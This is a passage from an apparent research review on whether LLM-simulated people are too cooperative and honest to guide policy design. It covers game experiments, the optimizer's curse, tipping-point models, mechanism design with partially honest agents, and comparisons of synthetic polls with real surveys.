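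Their explanation is that post-training fits a model to the conduct that people endorse, while base models also reflect how people actually behave. Retaliation and bluffing depend on earlier rounds, so the difference appears only after a round or two. This is plausible, but "endorse" here covers both nice conduct and conduct that is correct according to game theory. In the one-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to game theory than the base models' were, and in a one-round prisoner's dilemma the game-theoretic choice is to defect. A shift in that direction makes a model less nice. A correlation also ignores the overall level of cooperation, so a model that overestimated everyone's cooperation by 20 points would score as well as an accurate one.

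Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured cooperation itself in *Coopshift* and found that post-training usually lowered it. They tested seven families of open models at three stages: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds. When players could see the last 40 rounds, models at both post-trained stages cooperated less on average than the base models in all six games with a cooperative and an uncooperative option. In a public goods game, the base models contributed about 58 percent of the time and the fully trained ones about 37 percent. In a game where each of three players could pay to benefit the other two, the base models paid 54 percent of the time and the fully trained ones 10 percent. Showing 40 past rounds instead of two cut cooperation by about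 11 percentage points in the fully trained models and about 1 point in the base models.

This counts against the view that post-training simply makes models nice, but the evidence is limited. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and no people played the same games. In the game with two beneficiaries, the base models also cooperated about 54 percent of the time whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or barely more than the cost, much as a player would who did not understand the game and chose at random. In another game, however, they volunteered less often as the cost of volunteering rose, so they were not choosing at random everywhere.

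Part of the difficulty is that post-training covers many kinds of training. In one model family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a late round of instruction training raised cooperation again. In most of the pairs of models that Li and Shirado compared, the model trained to reason cooperated much less. Affonso found that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. We would expect this if companies reward somewhat different conduct, but they also choose different text for the earlier training.

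Models also don't seem to have a single level of niceness that training raises or lowers. In Affonso's games, a model that cooperated 70 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand a smaller share when it bargained.

### Playing selfish people

Post-training might cause problems later, when a researcher asks the model to play a selfish person and it can't do so convincingly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters, mostly from novels, in a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. They sorted the characters into four equal groups, from moral paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. They gave each model a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

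A language model then read the performance, listed everything that was out of character and gave each lapse between 1 and 5 points. The final score was:

score = 5 − 0.5 × (all points) − 0.1 × (points for the worst lapse) + 0.15 × (turns spoken)

A character who spoke ten times and had two lapses, worth 3 points and 2 points, would score 3.7. The averages across all the models were:

| Type of character | Average score |
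|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43, is between flawed but good people and egoists. This drop matters most for policy, since few taxpayers are villains but many put their own interests first. Among the villains' traits, the models lost the most points on hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness.

Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, but this is an inference because they did not test any base models. It would be wrong if base models showed the same drop, perhaps because manipulative characters are harder to write. The scoring model may also misjudge how a selfish person talks. Some results fit the explanation badly, since the models lost more points on "loyal" characters than on "cruel" ones.

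A model can also fail to play a villain without making the character too nice. In one scene, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 had to play two scheming monarchs probing each other for weaknesses, and it wrote a shouting match with physical threats. But a simulated tax cheat who announces his contempt for the tax office is no more useful to a designer than an honest taxpayer, because real tax cheats keep quiet.

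Horton and colleagues found that models can be selfish when a prompt tells them to be. But most persona prompts only give a person's age, job and schooling, and the model has to infer from these how selfish that person would be. Binz and colleagues tested whether such details help predict individuals. They put facts about each participant before the transcript, including age, gender, education and, where available, questionnaire results. This barely changed the fit (d = −0.02 to 0.02).

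### What people write and what they do

A base model learns from what people write, and that writing may show people behaving better than they do. Someone who returns a lost wallet usually has more reason to post about it than someone who keeps one. But novels, crime reports and complaints about housemates contain plenty of bad behaviour, so it isn't obvious whether the text as a whole makes people look better or worse than they are.

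Some evidence suggests that wording learned from text makes models cooperate. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of four open models play each other in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. When asked only for a choice, with no reasoning, the three larger models cooperated in every round. The researchers then changed one feature of the prompt at a time. Removing the name of the game or rescaling the payoffs made little difference to these three models, but replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" reduced cooperation to between 36 and 52 percent. In six new dilemmas with random payoffs and the same neutral labels, cooperation ranged from 0 to 39 percent.

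They also looked inside the smallest of the four, Llama-3-8B, which processes a prompt in 32 layers. After each layer, they checked which action the model would have chosen if it had stopped there. It leaned towards defecting for roughly the first three-quarters of the layers. Then the probability of cooperating rose sharply to 95 percent, before the last layer brought it down to 39 percent. In the much larger Llama-3-70B, a similar surge ended at 82 percent. The small model showed no surge when the labels were neutral.

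Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the same tendency to cooperate in a base model, so post-training can't have created it in that model. The most likely source is ordinary text, in which "cooperate" nearly always describes the better thing to do. One base model is weak evidence, but researchers can easily check for this effect by renaming the options and seeing whether the simulated people stay as generous. The check isn't conclusive, because real people also react to the names of real policies.

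Simulated players may also be nicer because they have no money at stake, and their training text is full of people saying what they would do when they had nothing to lose either. Researchers can't pay a language model, but they could give the model's exact prompt to two groups of people and pay only one group. If the unpaid group behaved like the model and the paid group gave less, the lack of money at stake would be a good explanation for the model's generosity.

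A model loses nothing by giving away imaginary money, but that can't fully explain why some models are generous. OpenAI's o1 played for the same imaginary dollars as GPT-4o and contributed to the public good far less often.

### Remembering the textbook

Teo's theory that models retrieve textbook solutions starts from a decomposition that is common in behavioural economics:

human choice = strategic choice + δ

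model's choice = strategic choice

The strategic choice is what someone with unlimited ability to calculate would do. The correction δ is whatever real people do differently, and Teo attributes it to the limits of human calculation. In the ultimatum game, δ accounts for the people who angrily turn down a dollar out of ten. The solutions to well-known games appear many times in a model's training text, so it can repeat them without calculating, and its δ in those games should be about zero. In games missing from that text, it should make errors that follow a different pattern from human ones.

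Teo's table of earlier studies includes several models that were fairer or more cooperative than people. This theory alone can't explain them, because it predicts that simulated people would be less nice than real ones. His paper reports no new experiment, but Teo writes that the theory would be refuted by, among other things, a model that departed from the textbook answer in a well-known game in the same structured way as people do, without being prompted to. The generous models also depart from the textbook answer, but so far not in the way people do.

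The theory fits the uncooperative models better. Llama-3-8B cooperated in only 2 percent of rounds when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos named the prisoner's dilemma in the prompt. When they kept the same payoffs but didn't name the game, it cooperated about half the time, with wide variation between runs. It seems to have defected because it recognised the game.

Memory could also produce too much cooperation. Textbooks explain that defecting in the prisoner's dilemma always gives a player a higher payoff, but also that both players would be better off if they both cooperated. A model might repeat either point. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Human cooperation rates in studies of the dilemma run from about 20 to 50 percent, but each model was either far more cooperative than that or entirely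 uncooperative.

Models' training data may also include the results of the experiments. This would tend to make the models look more human in famous games, which is a problem for anyone who validates a simulation on those games. But they don't seem to be reproducing the published results on public goods games. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, eight of eleven models roughly matched people's contributions in the first round, and none did by the last. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start and only one contributed less, although the decline in people's contributions is among the best-known findings in the field. A simple program that followed Fischbacher and colleagues' rule for conditional cooperators reproduced the decline, with contributions falling from 48 percent of its money to 7 percent.

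### What the simulation leaves out

Some of the niceness comes from the design of the simulation, not from the model. Simulated people can only do what the simulation allows. The taxpayers in the LLM Economist, for example, filed no tax returns, so they couldn't falsify them. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such details matter, using a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to play everyone.

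The first simulations were of public goods games that earlier researchers had run with people. In one, people contributed 60 percent of their money when it was called the "Teamwork Game" and 40 percent when it was called the "Taxation Game". The name had a larger effect on the simulated players, who gave more than 60 percent in the first case and less than 40 percent in the second. Letting players see each other's contributions raised giving by 6 percentage points among people and by about 25 in the simulation, from roughly 35 to 60 percent. The 25-point figure is rough because there were only five simulated games in each condition, but a town that used it to decide whether to publish a list of donors would expect far too large an increase in donations.

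This kind of exaggeration isn't quite the same as niceness, since the name "Taxation Game" made the simulated players stingier than people. It suggests that the model responds to a cue in the prompt more consistently than a group of people would, because some people would not notice the game's name or would not care. Sreedhar and colleagues also ran a five-round version with both kinds of player. Contributions fell from 75 to 55 percent among players with the "Teamwork" label and rose from 30 to 45 percent among those with the "Taxation" label. The average therefore hardly changed, whereas contributions in real groups would usually have declined.

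The researchers next simulated a classroom with a professor and three students, who received five assignments. The professor's policy on late work was lenient, medium or harsh, and in some versions the students also faced a midterm exam or an especially hard assignment. The researchers ran each of the nine combinations five times. No student proposed cheating when everyone was in one room. The researchers then added an office for the professor and a workroom where students could talk among themselves. Students still never proposed cheating under the lenient policy, but they did in two of the fifteen runs under the medium policy. Under the harsh policy, they proposed it most often when they had both the midterm and the hard assignment.

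Both versions used the same model and the same student personalities. A college that tested its late policy in the single room would have concluded that even the harshest rule causes no cheating.

The last experiment was about returning shopping carts. Simulated shoppers usually returned the cart even when they were "far from the receptacle" or had a child with them. They did so less often when the prompt said that they had parked across the parking lot or that the child was five months old. A simulated shopper's situation includes only what the prompt mentions, so good behaviour looks easy when the prompt leaves out inconveniences that real shoppers can see, such as how far they have to walk or how young their child is.

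Sreedhar and colleagues added the private room because they were looking for cheating. They acknowledge that if researchers have to build in a route to every kind of misbehaviour, they will see only the kinds they had already thought of. Sreedhar and colleagues hope that private channels and clearly stated stakes will be useful in many simulations, though two examples can't establish that. Researchers would still need both even if they changed the model.

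## When does extra goodwill make the wrong rule look best?

Simulated people can be much too nice without affecting the choice between rules. Suppose a city drafts three letters reminding people to pay overdue parking fines. The letters would get 40, 45 and 52 percent of real recipients to pay, but 60, 65 and 72 percent of simulated recipients, who are more conscientious. The city would overestimate how much it would collect, but it would still send the best letter.

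The ranking survives because the error is the same 20 points for every letter. Errors of different sizes can be harmless too, if they are small compared with the real differences between the rules. The simulation picks the worse of two rules only if

error for the worse rule − error for the better rule > true advantage of the better rule

In the earlier choice between a compulsory levy and a voluntary pot, the error affected only the results for the pot, so the simulation could easily make the pot look better than the levy when it was actually worse.

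Even an error that is equal for every option can mislead the city if it compares simulated results with real ones instead of with each other. If its records show that phone calls now get 60 percent of people to pay, the best letter looks like an improvement because it gets 72 percent in the simulation. The city would then replace the calls with a letter that actually gets 52 percent. This mistake is easy to make because a government usually has real data on its current policy and none on the alternatives.

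### Whether to check claims

For another illustration, take a town that offers a grant of $1,000. There are 400 ineligible people who could falsely claim it, and checks costing $60,000 would stop them all. Without checks, the town loses $1,000 for each person who cheats:

loss without checks = 400 × $1,000 × share who cheat

The loss equals the cost of the checks when 15 percent cheat. Below that share, going without checks is cheaper.

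| Share who cheat | False claims | Loss without checks | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (simulated) | 20 | $20,000 | No checks, by $40,000 |
| 15% (break-even) | 60 | $60,000 | No difference |
| 30% (real) | 120 | $120,000 | Checks, by $60,000 |

A town that trusted the simulated 5 percent would drop the checks and then lose $120,000 to save $60,000.

The recommendation depends only on which side of 15 percent the simulated share falls. If the simulation predicted 20 percent and the real share were 80 percent, it would be wrong by 60 points and still give the right advice. If it predicted 14 percent and the real share were 16 percent, it would give the wrong advice, but the mistake would cost only $4,000. The town can therefore work out how accurate the simulation needs to be before running it. The general formula is:

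break-even share = cost of checks / (people who could cheat × value of a false claim × share of false claims that the checks stop)

Checks that stopped only 80 percent of false claims would raise the break-even share to 18.75 percent. It would also rise if the checks delayed payments or turned away eligible people, since the town should include those harms in the cost of checking. The town should compare the break-even share with the share of people who would cheat once they knew that nobody was checking, which may be much higher than the share who cheat now.

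The US government faced a much larger version of this choice in 2020, when the Small Business Administration (SBA) paid emergency grants to businesses hit by the pandemic. The grants were worth $1,000 per employee, up to $10,000, and were supposed to arrive within three days. The law directed the SBA to verify eligibility by accepting applicants' own statements, made under penalty of perjury, according to the agency's Office of Inspector General (SBA OIG, 2025). The $20 billion budget ran out in a little over three months.

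An earlier report, SBA OIG (2021), identified 542,897 sole proprietors who claimed more than one employee but gave no employer identification number, which suggested that they had no employees. They were entitled to at most $1,000 each, or $543 million in total, but received about $4 billion, or roughly $7,400 each. According to the trade publication Banking Dive, the SBA disputed parts of the report, replying that the law required it to accept self-certification and that the limit of $1,000 per employee was its own policy.

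Some of these applicants may have misread the form, so the figures don't measure how many people lied. But the agency could have found the suspicious applications in its own data. Following up each one at $100 would have cost about $54 million, compared with overpayments of about $3.5 billion. Nobody tested this scheme on simulated people first. If someone had, and the simulated business owners had reported their staff numbers honestly, the test would have supported paying without checks, especially as the money was needed urgently.

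### Tipping points

In the grant example, each extra cheat costs the town another $1,000, so a small error about people's honesty has a small effect. A small error can have a large effect when people decide what to do by watching each other. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Mark Granovetter (1978) gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he suggested the model could also describe strikes, migration and the spread of birth control. It also suits the conditional cooperators in public goods games.

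A hypothetical village of 100 households needs its drains cleared. It can organise a voluntary rota or hire a contractor. After his fee, the contractor is worth as much to the village as a rota of 60 households. One household will join the rota even if nobody else does (a threshold of 0), another will join once one other has (a threshold of 1), and so on up to a household that waits for 99 others. The household with a threshold of 0 joins first, which brings in the household with a threshold of 1, and eventually all 100 join.

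If the household with a threshold of 1 waits for two others instead, the same household starts the rota, but nobody is willing to be second, so the rota ends with one member. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. If only the simulated village had the slightly more willing household, the simulation would favour the rota by 100 to 60, but the real village would end up with one household clearing all the drains.

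Granovetter wrote the process as an equation:

share taking part next = F(share taking part now)

Here F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Participation stops growing when the two shares are equal. According to *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), everybody joins only if more than L people have thresholds of L or less, for every L from zero to one less than the size of the group. The changed village fails this condition at L = 1 because only one household has a threshold of 1 or less.

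The spread of thresholds can matter more than the average. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent. If the standard deviation is 10 points, fewer than 1 percent of people ever join. If it is 15 points, about 5 percent join even if nobody else does, and participation then climbs to 9, 14, 23, 46 and 92 percent before reaching everyone. Granovetter found that participation jumps from about 6 percent to nearly everyone when the standard deviation passes about 12.2, because a wider spread includes more people willing to join early.

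A simulation can therefore also make a voluntary scheme that would work look hopeless, if the simulated villagers have the right average willingness but are too similar. Simulated players do tend to be too similar. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found this with Llama 4 and again with Qwen3, the next closest match to people. But we can't put their figures straight into Granovetter's model, because they measured how often each player cooperated, and the model requires the point at which each player would start.

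Even a perfectly realistic simulation could mislead a designer who ran it once. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city in which thresholds from 0 to 99 percent are equally common. There is a 37 percent chance that nobody in a crowd has a threshold of 0, in which case nobody acts. There is a further 14 percent chance that exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, in which case only that person acts. So in just over half of all crowds, at most one person acts.

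Macy and Evtushenko found that the process is less fragile if people are slightly erratic. They let people depart from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time on average, and let them drop out after joining. When people in groups of 100 at Granovetter's tipping point followed their thresholds exactly, participation spread to nearly everyone in only a quarter of the groups. With the random departures, it spread to everyone in all the groups within 25 steps. The outcome remained hard to predict in groups of ten.

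Real people are surely a bit erratic, so a large voluntary scheme is probably sturdier than the drain rota. But simulated people may not be erratic. A model that gives the same answer every time would behave like one of Granovetter's rigid villagers, and a village simulated with it could get stuck where a real one would not.

### Picking the highest score

Designers often compare many rules, and some of the rules will rely on goodwill more than others. We can describe the result with a simple formula:

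score = true value + b × reliance on goodwill

The number b measures how much the simulation exaggerates people's goodwill. It is zero if simulated people are exactly as nice as real ones, and negative if they are less nice, as some reasoning models are.

Suppose a national park can collect its entrance fee at a staffed gate or through an honesty box. The gate has a true value of 10 and a reliance of 1, because a few visitors could sneak in by a side path. The honesty box has a true value of 8 and a reliance of 4. In the simulation, the gate scores 10 + b and the box scores 8 + 4b, so the box ranks first once b is greater than 2/3. At b = 0.5, both scores are too high, but the gate still ranks first, by 10.5 to 10. At b = 1, the box ranks first, by 12 to 11, and the park chooses a rule that it expects to be worth 12 but is really worth 8.

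The winning rule would probably do worse than its estimate even if b were zero. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered estimates that are right on average but have random errors, as they would if the park tested each rule on a small simulated group. A rule is more likely to come top if its error is positive, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. If three rules are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. The figure is 0.56 with two rules and 1.54 with ten.

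The problem is smaller when some rules are clearly better than others. If the true values of three rules are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the designer picks the best rule 73 percent of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.21 and the success rate rises to 92 percent. (These disappointments come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. An error in their own simulation had made the published ones much too small.)

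Yakov Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) include a short proof that the curse doesn't depend on a bell curve. The chosen rule's estimate is at least as high as the truly best rule's, and its true value is no higher. So its overestimate is at least as large as the best rule's, which averages zero.

Exaggerated goodwill can produce the same curse without any random error. The more designs a planner tries, the more likely it is that one of them relies heavily on goodwill and gets a large undeserved bonus. The table illustrates this with b equal to 1 and with true value and reliance independent across designs, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Figures are averages relative to a typical design.

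| Designs tried | Score of the chosen design | Its true value | True value of the best design tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Trying more designs still raises the true value of the chosen one here. But the planner's overestimate also rises, from 0.40 to 1.77, and the gap between the chosen design and the best one grows from 0.16 to 0.74. If the designs that relied most on goodwill also tended to be the worst, and b were large enough, trying more designs would lead the planner to choose a worse one. This matters for automated planners like the one in the LLM Economist, which can try far more designs than a committee could.

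*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the overestimate, in a setting where AI systems propose changes to themselves and keep those that test best:

overestimate = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is how many standard deviations above average the best candidate is expected to score. In the table, h² is one half because true value and goodwill contribute equally to the variation. For ten designs, σ is 1.41 and κ is 1.54, so the overestimate is 1.09.

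The paper also considers a designer who keeps a change only if it raises the score. Suppose a change would do harm of size e, and the test has random errors with a standard deviation of e. The change passes only if the error is greater than e, which happens about one time in six. When it passes, the error averages 1.53e, so the harmful change looks, on average, like an improvement of about half of e. A designer who adopted every change that scored well could end up with several harmful ones.

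Testing each rule on more simulated people would shrink the random errors but not b. If every simulated visitor is too honest, a test with 10,000 of them only measures the wrong score more precisely. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) makes a similar point about statistical models. Researchers often guard against the winner's curse by using one set of data to choose a policy and another to evaluate it. This works if the errors are random, but if the model errs systematically, the second set can lead to the same mistake.

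Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this with the problem of assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. They built an artificial dataset in which no assignment could do better than a random one, and the standard evaluation method still showed employment gains of about 60 percent. Published estimates for real assignment methods ranged from 22 to 75 percent. After hearing of the criticism, one of the teams behind those estimates established gains with a method that doesn't depend on a model, so the flawed evaluation doesn't mean that matching fails. Bastani and colleagues also reviewed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from policies designed with data. Fifty-three evaluated the policy with a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same model they had used to choose it.

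One of their mathematical examples shows how a model can be accurate nearly everywhere and still lead to a terrible decision. Applied to checks, the example would be an office deciding what share of claims to pay without checking. The benefit rises steadily to 100 points when the share reaches 99 percent, because the office saves on staff. It then falls to zero at 100 percent, because everyone learns that there are no checks. A straight line fitted to plentiful data from every level would typically be off by only about 6 points. But it predicts a benefit of 99.5 points with no checks, so the office abolishes them and gets no benefit. Fitting a second line to fresh data would lead to the same decision.

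A simulated population could fail in the same way. Simulated claimants might behave like real ones under every rule a government has tried, because those rules all include some checks. That would be little evidence of how real claimants would behave under a new rule without checks, and a search for cheap rules would quickly find such a rule.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting for random errors by pulling high estimates back towards what the designer expected beforehand. That would lower the park's forecast, but if the park pulled both scores back by the same proportion, the honesty box would still come first. The reduction would have to be larger for rules that rely more on goodwill, and the park can't work out how much larger without some idea of b.

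### When one honest person is enough

Economists usually design mechanisms for selfish people, but some goals can't be achieved under that assumption. A small amount of honesty can make them achievable, so it can matter a great deal if simulated people are even slightly too honest.

In the standard problem, a planner's preferred outcome depends on facts that the participants know and the planner does not. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing only their own action. A mechanism implements the planner's goal if, whatever the facts are, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes the planner wants. In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, Eric Maskin (1999) showed which goals a planner can implement when participants are selfish.

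Suppose a hamlet of seven residents will build a park, a library or a pool, and the planner wants the project that the most residents truly rank first. Three rank the park first, two the library and two the pool, so the park is the right choice. If the two pool supporters, who had ranked the library second, change their minds and put it first, the library has four supporters and should win.

An ordinary vote doesn't guarantee this. If all seven vote for the park, no single resident can change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently and the hamlet builds the park.

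No mechanism can solve the problem if all seven are selfish, because the goal violates a condition that Maskin called monotonicity. The condition applies when an outcome is right in one situation and wrong in another. It requires that some participant liked the outcome at least as much as some alternative in the first situation and likes it less than that alternative in the second. In the hamlet, nobody's preference between the park and either of the other projects has changed. Nobody has gained a reason to act differently, so any set of actions that was an equilibrium leading to the park before the change is still one afterwards.

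Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, proved that a single slightly honest participant is enough to remove this obstacle. A partially honest person tells the truth if lying would not get them a better outcome, but lies if it would. The theorem has four conditions:

- There are at least three participants.
- At least one is partially honest, though the planner need not know which one.
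- All the participants know the true situation, which here means everybody's rankings.
- The goal satisfies "no veto power": if everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks an outcome top, the planner must count it as right.

Most familiar voting rules meet the last condition, including the hamlet's goal of building the project with the most first choices.

In the mechanism Dutta and Sen use for the proof, each resident reports everyone's rankings, names a project and picks a positive whole number. If at least six of the seven report the same rankings and name the same project, and that project is the right one for those rankings, the hamlet builds it. Otherwise, the resident with the highest number chooses the project, and a fixed order breaks ties.

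If all seven tell the truth, nobody can change the outcome alone, so truth-telling is an equilibrium. Now suppose the library should win, but all seven report the old rankings and name the park. If they were all selfish, nobody would have a reason to change their answer, since one dissenter can't affect the result. But a partially honest resident would rather report the true rankings when doing so leaves the result the same, as it does here because the other six still agree, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

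If the residents do not all agree, at least six of them could each take control of the decision by naming a higher number. Each would refrain only if the hamlet were already building their favourite project. In that case at least six people rank the same project top, and the no-veto-power condition makes it the right one. Every equilibrium therefore gives the planner what she wants.

The mechanism works only if at least one resident is partially honest, and a simulated group could easily include one when the real group does not. If each simulated resident had a 60 percent chance of being partially honest, independently of the others, a group of seven would include at least one 99.8 percent of the time. If the real chance were 10 percent, a group of seven would include one only 52 percent of the time, and in the remaining groups the lie about the park would be stable.

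In this case, though, the optimism built into the simulation may be justified. Real people in the die-roll experiments passed up most of what they could have gained by lying, which takes much more honesty than telling the truth when lying would gain them nothing. A rule that works if one person in seven is slightly honest seems much safer than an honesty box. Dutta and Sen also extend the result to groups in which one particular person has any chance, however small, of being honest.

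The other conditions are harder to meet. Seven neighbours might know each other's rankings, but the citizens of a country do not. Groups of two are harder too, and some goals remain out of reach for them even if both people are partially honest. The contest over who can name the highest number is a device for the proof that few governments would want to use. (Dutta and Sen avoid it in some economic settings, provided that everyone is partially honest.)

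The kind of honesty matters as well. *Treading a fine line* (Lombardi and Yoshihara, 2017) studies people who care about being truthful only about a group that includes themselves. This narrower honesty could weaken the theorem. In the hamlet, if the only honest resident is a park supporter who cares about being truthful only about herself, she has no reason to correct the lie, because her own ranking was never false.

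### Rules that are most exposed

Rules that depend on self-reporting are among the most likely to look better than they are when simulated people have too much goodwill. In the United States, for example, employers report wages to the tax authority, the IRS, and withhold tax from them, while sole proprietors' business income gets little or no outside reporting. The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) put misreporting at 1 percent for wages and 55 percent for this business income. The US Government Accountability Office likewise finds that the accuracy of people's tax returns is closely tied to whether third parties also report their income.

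Self-employed people may differ from employees, and some make honest mistakes, so the reporting rules aren't the only cause of the gap. But the gap is large enough that a simulation with honest taxpayers could be badly wrong about a tax on self-reported income while being roughly right about a tax on wages.

Voluntary contributions create a similar risk, and a further one if people's willingness to contribute depends on what others do, as in the drain rota. Some schemes also need volunteers to report or punish neighbours who break the rules. These schemes could look worse in a simulation than they are, because simulated players can be too reluctant to punish.

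Weak checks matter because honesty then depends on conscience rather than fear of being caught. If an office checks one claim in ten and fines cheats $2,000, a false claim for $1,000 has a 90 percent chance of gaining $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of costing $2,000. The average gain is $700, and only goodwill stops people from taking it. With a fine of $10,000, a false claim loses $100 on average. A selfish person who doesn't enjoy gambling would then claim honestly, so the simulated claimants' excess honesty would hardly matter.

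Exposure is also high if a few people can do great damage. If false claims in the town's grant scheme could reach $10,000 instead of $1,000, the break-even share would fall from 15 percent to 1.5 percent, or six of the 400 people. Even a simulation with the right share of cheats could then miss them. If 1.5 percent of simulated people would cheat, a random sample of 50 has a 47 percent chance of including no cheats.

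## How well do simulated samples predict surveys and experiments?

Whether simulated people's extra goodwill leads a designer to choose the wrong rule depends on how large the simulation's errors are. Researchers have mostly measured those errors by comparing simulated samples with surveys and experiments on real people. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers were predicting four different things: people's average opinion, differences between groups, the effect of a treatment such as a leaflet, and what people actually do.

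Suppose a city wants more households to compost their food waste. Half of the households own their homes and half rent. The table gives invented results for the real city and a simulated one.

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for composting | 60% | 60% |
| Support among owners | 70% | 90% |
| Support among renters | 50% | 30% |
| Rise in support after a leaflet | 2 points | 8 points |
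| Households that compost | 15% | 50% |

The simulated average is exactly right, but only because the errors for owners and renters cancel out. Even getting both groups right would not show that the simulation can predict the leaflet's effect, since the poll covers people who haven't read it. Nor would it show how many people will compost, since supporting composting is easier than keeping a smelly bin in the kitchen. A simulation can also get the leaflet's effect right and the average wrong. If it showed the leaflet raising support from 80 to 82 percent, the effect would be correct but the average would be 20 points off.

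### Average opinion

Argyle and colleagues, who introduced silicon sampling, tested it on votes in three American presidential elections. *AI-generated survey data*, an online methods guide, reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between GPT-3's predictions and the votes of the real people whose backstories it was given. GPT-3 was trained before the last of these elections, in 2020, so it can't have remembered that result. But the backstories included people's party loyalties, and a strong Republican's vote is usually easy to guess.

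Opinions are harder to predict than votes. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT play survey participants and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. But its individual ratings varied less than real people's, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings often differed from the real ones.

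Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has published a series of tests since then. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the company tried to build the best simulated poll it could. The poll was about 2 points off on approval of President Trump and on which party people would vote for in Congress, but up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters have asked about presidential approval for decades, so a model's training data includes many past answers, but a government considering a new policy usually needs to ask about something less familiar.

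The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit polling organisation, compared digital twins with high-quality polls in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026). It concluded that the simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly. They were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

An upcoming election is a cleaner test than an old poll because no model can have been trained on the result. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight created 1,000 personas in each of 14 states with competitive races. It matched the mix of personas to the 2024 election results and to recent figures on party loyalty. It then asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol for the probability that each persona would vote for each party. Verasight fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with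 preliminary returns and with the polling averages from the same day.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The first row gives the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss across states, so large misses count for more. Without each method's average lean, the errors would be about 6.0 and 5.1 points, so the two methods differed less in how well they captured differences between states than in overall error.

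With only fourteen races, a difference of one correct winner means very little. Verasight also has a commercial interest in the success of human surveys, and it built the simulation that lost. It set the forecasts in advance and so couldn't adjust them afterwards, but a company that sold simulated voters might have built better ones. Still, even this simulation relied on human data, since Verasight took the figures on party loyalty from Pew's surveys.

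### Differences between groups

An accurate overall average can hide large errors for subgroups. In Verasight's first test, simulated results were within 4 points of the human results on frequently asked political questions, according to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. For subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and was as high as 30 for the smallest ones.

In the Pew report's chapter on public opinion, the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Verasight found the opposite error in the Senate races, where the gaps between groups of simulated voters were too small, although they were in roughly the right directions (a correlation of 0.79 with a large voter poll). The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

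How researchers collect answers may explain some of this disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a policy. If a model gives each persona the most likely answer for its group, simulated support will be 100 percent in the first group and zero in the second, and the gap will grow from 20 points to 100. Verasight avoided this problem by asking for probabilities, but a model that put the groups at 55 and 45 percent would make the gap too small. A designer can't correct every simulation by shrinking its group differences, because some simulations already understate them.

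These errors matter when a policy affects groups differently. A city might decide that a composting charge is too divisive because the simulated renters hated it, when real renters were only slightly less keen than owners. If the simulation made the groups too similar, the city might miss a real conflict.

Digital twins should help with such problems because they contain information about particular people. Park and colleagues' interview-based twins had a relative accuracy of 85 percent on a major American social survey. This figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. For example, if people gave the same answer 80 percent of the time and their twins matched them 68 percent of the time, the score would be 85 percent.

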